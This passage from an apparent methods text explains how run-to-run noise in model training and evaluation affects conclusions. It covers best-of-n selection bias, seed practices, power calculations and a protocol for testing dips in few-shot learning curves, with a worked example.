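Part of the best run's lead is also luck with the validation examples. Suppose the runs' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a small validation set adds random errors with the same standard deviation. The run that scores best out of 10 then appears 4.4 points better than average but is actually 2.2 points better. The best of 50 appears 6.4 points better but is actually 3.2 points better, so the 40 extra runs add only one point of real improvement.

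Zhang and colleagues found that selecting the best of too many runs can lower test performance. They trained 50 models per dataset, repeatedly drew random subsets, and recorded the test score of the model with the best validation score in each subset. As the subsets grew, expected validation performance kept rising, but expected test performance eventually fell. They attribute the drop to overfitting the validation set and recommend 5 or 10 runs.

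The fall in test score may be partly specific to these 50 models. With many draws, the procedure keeps picking the same few models, so the end of the curve depends on how those few happened to score on a small test set. In the simple model above, more runs never lower the expected test score. The advice is still sound, because most of the benefit comes from the first few runs.

When plotting performance against the number of training examples, reporting the best score from x runs is useful if the eventual user will also train x models and keep the best one. Every training-set size then needs the same x. If a curve shows the best of ten runs at 100 examples but a single run at 200, it can dip at 200 just because fewer models were trained there.

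### What researchers actually do

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, examined how 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 used seeds. In 24 of them, the researchers fixed a single seed, often citing reproducibility. In another 24, they compared models using runs that differed only in the seed. Bethard calls both practices risky, and they showed no sign of declining. The search covered only papers containing the phrase "random seed", so it probably missed many that used a single seed without mentioning it.

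There is a strong case against relying on a single seed. Runs that vary only the seed still show just a small part of what a method can do, because other settings would give other scores. This matters for claims that one model is generally better than another. It matters less for a shot-count curve, which usually describes one training recipe, provided that the runs also use different examples. Bethard's advice to tune the seed like any other setting suits someone who wants one good model, but it would hide the variation that a stability study is meant to measure.

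Testing can be as noisy as training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine published models 20 times each on mathematics problems. The scores varied most on AIME'24, a competition with only 30 problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The reported improvements of several recent methods over a 1.5-billion-parameter model all fell within the range of that model's repeated scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations.

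The reported standard deviation is 5 to 15 points, but independent answers to 30 problems can't produce one above 9.1, so the upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation. A gain that falls within the range of single scores may also still be real. With a standard deviation of 5 and ten evaluations of each model, a gain of 5 points would be significant even though many single scores overlap. More importantly, the repeated evaluations all test the same trained models, as in the GPT-3.5 study of food policy, so they don't measure training noise.

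Several teams measured their own training noise in 2026. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The team spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes, then trained one recipe with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect the team had measured, so the results no longer supported five conclusions it had already written down. The test's sampling error, the only uncertainty that many papers report, was ±3.4 points.

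The team calculated that for 90% power, which raises the 16 in the formula to 21, it would need about 11 runs per condition to confirm its largest effect and 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. It could not do that many runs in either case. These figures are also rough, because they use a standard deviation of 4.4 estimated from three runs. The confidence interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7, so the 40 could be anything from 11 to nearly 1,600.

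Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, drew up a seed budget for a speech-recognition model. They trained it with six seeds and compared its error rates for different groups of speakers. The six runs' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings like those in training, but differed by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection. A σ measured on data like the training set can therefore be far too small for a claim about other kinds of data. Similarly, BERT runs with nearly the same MNLI scores had different scores on HANS.

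By the same formula, detecting a difference of 0.5 in one of Ginjala and colleagues' fairness ratios would take 5 runs per condition for ethnicity and 94 for accent. They describe such figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also found that the number of runs needed fell by more than half when the model trained on more varied data, so a number calculated for one setup doesn't apply to another.

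One threshold for comparing two single runs is 2.77σ, which is 1.96 × √2 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts a model to recognise objects in images from a few examples, uses a threshold that is too low. Most of its comparisons rest on single runs, and it advises treating differences below about one point as ties. However, three seeds of one configuration gave a standard deviation that averaged 28% of the mean score. The 2.77σ threshold would therefore be 78% of the mean score, so one point is enough only on a dataset where the model scores about 1.3 out of 100 or less.

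### A protocol for a shot-count curve

1. Before the first run, choose the training-set sizes, the metric and the smallest difference that matters.
2. For every repeat, draw new examples and use a new seed. Within a repeat, use nested samples, so that each larger set contains the smaller ones.
3. Keep the batch size and the number of steps the same at every size, or report both next to the scores.
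4. Test every model on the same items, and use none of them to choose settings or checkpoints.
5. Plot every run as a point, with the average and its confidence interval on top.
6. Give the number of failed runs at each size, and count them in the average.
7. If the curve seems to dip, choose the two sizes to compare and test the dip with fresh runs only.

Redrawing examples requires a large enough pool. Two random draws of 400 from a pool of 587 labelled emails have about 273 emails in common, and two draws of 587 are identical. This growing overlap is enough to shrink the spread between runs towards the right of the learning curve. Drawing a conclusion about training sets of 400 in general requires a pool several times that size. With a smaller pool, the conclusion applies only to that pool.

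Estimating a failure rate takes many runs. If one run in ten fails on average, five runs will all succeed 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Showing that the failure rate has risen from 10% to 30% takes about 60 runs at each training-set size.

A dip needs to be tested on fresh runs because dips are more likely to be noticed when chance has exaggerated them. If eight training set sizes have the same expected performance, about half of all curves will still contain two sizes that differ significantly at the 5% level, and in at least a quarter, a larger training set will look significantly worse than a smaller one. Testing a dip on the runs that revealed it would confirm many of these chance differences.

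Repetition is also worthwhile when nobody suspects a problem. Verma rechecked the book's earlier findings with the same formula, kept one, dropped another that was based on a single seed, and found that a third was stronger than first written.

### From pilot runs to a verdict

In this invented example, someone fine-tunes a classifier on 200 examples and then on 400, and accuracy falls. Separate searches led to a batch size of 8 for 200 examples and 32 for 400. Training lasts ten epochs in both cases, so the smaller set gets 250 steps and the larger one gets 130.

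A pilot with five draws gives these scores:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 examples | 74 | 70 | 77 | 72 | 75 | 73.6 |
| 400 examples | 71 | 71 | 72 | 70 | 73 | 71.4 |
| Difference | −3 | +1 | −5 | −2 | −2 | −2.2 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 2.2, and the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from −4.9 to +0.5. Because the interval includes zero, the fall could be real or due to chance.

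The smallest drop that would matter is 2 points. With a standard deviation of 2.17, the formula for nested samples gives 7.85 × 2.17² / 2², which rounds up to 10 draws. But that standard deviation was estimated from only five pairs and may well be too low. A cautious plan uses 3.4 instead, a value chosen so that it would be too low only one time in five. That gives 23 draws, or 25 after allowing for the t-test.

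The 25 fresh draws, excluding the pilot, give an average difference of −1.9 points with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The confidence interval runs from −3.1 to −0.7, so accuracy does fall under these settings. An interval from −0.9 to +1.1 would also have settled the question, by ruling out a fall of 2 points. None of the 50 runs fails, which rules out a failure rate above about 11% at either size.

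To test whether the extra examples cause the fall, the next 25 runs use the same sets of 400 examples, but with a batch size of 8 and five epochs, which makes 250 steps. They score 1.2 points *higher* on average than the runs with 200 examples, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.3.

The fall was repeatable, but the extra examples did not cause it. Either the larger batches or the fewer steps did, and it would take one more set of runs to tell which. The right response is to change the settings and keep the 200 extra examples.

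### Whether repeated runs cost too much

The whole example takes 85 runs, or about seven hours of computing at five minutes each. The runs process about 230,000 training examples, counting repeats. That is roughly as many as four runs of the Greek recipe that the team repeated with three seeds, although the Greek examples are much longer. Few-shot fine-tuning takes little compute because the training sets are small, so compute is a weaker reason to avoid repeating runs here than elsewhere. Testing the 85 models may take longer than training them, especially if they write long answers.

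The objection that repeated runs are too expensive is much stronger for pretraining. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single runs because repeating them is "often prohibitively expensive", and instead checks that the same trends appear at several model sizes and in several training setups. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) repeats its comparison with three seeds only at its smallest scale. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for nearly every pretraining comparison, with models of up to 3.1 billion parameters. One of its runs diverged, and a study with a single seed could have missed this or mistaken it for the normal result.

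Three runs are enough when the effect is large compared with the noise. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, all three comparisons were significant at p < 0.005 despite the small number of seeds. But with three runs per condition, only differences of about three standard deviations or more can be detected reliably. Pretraining losses often vary so little between runs that three standard deviations is a small difference, but for a few-shot classifier with a standard deviation of 5 points, it is 15 points.

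When it isn't feasible to repeat every condition separately, one set of runs can sometimes be used for several comparisons. The Greek study had 15 models trained with different data and recipes, some with a second training phase. No single comparison between recipes was reliable, but the models with the second phase differed from those without it by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008). This approach works for a question that divides all the runs into two groups, but it can't show whether one particular recipe is better than another.

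Someone who can do only one run per condition can still apply the 2.77σ threshold, but σ has to be estimated from repeated runs of a similar model on a similar task. With σ = 5 points, two single runs have to differ by about 14 points before the difference is unlikely to be run-to-run variation.
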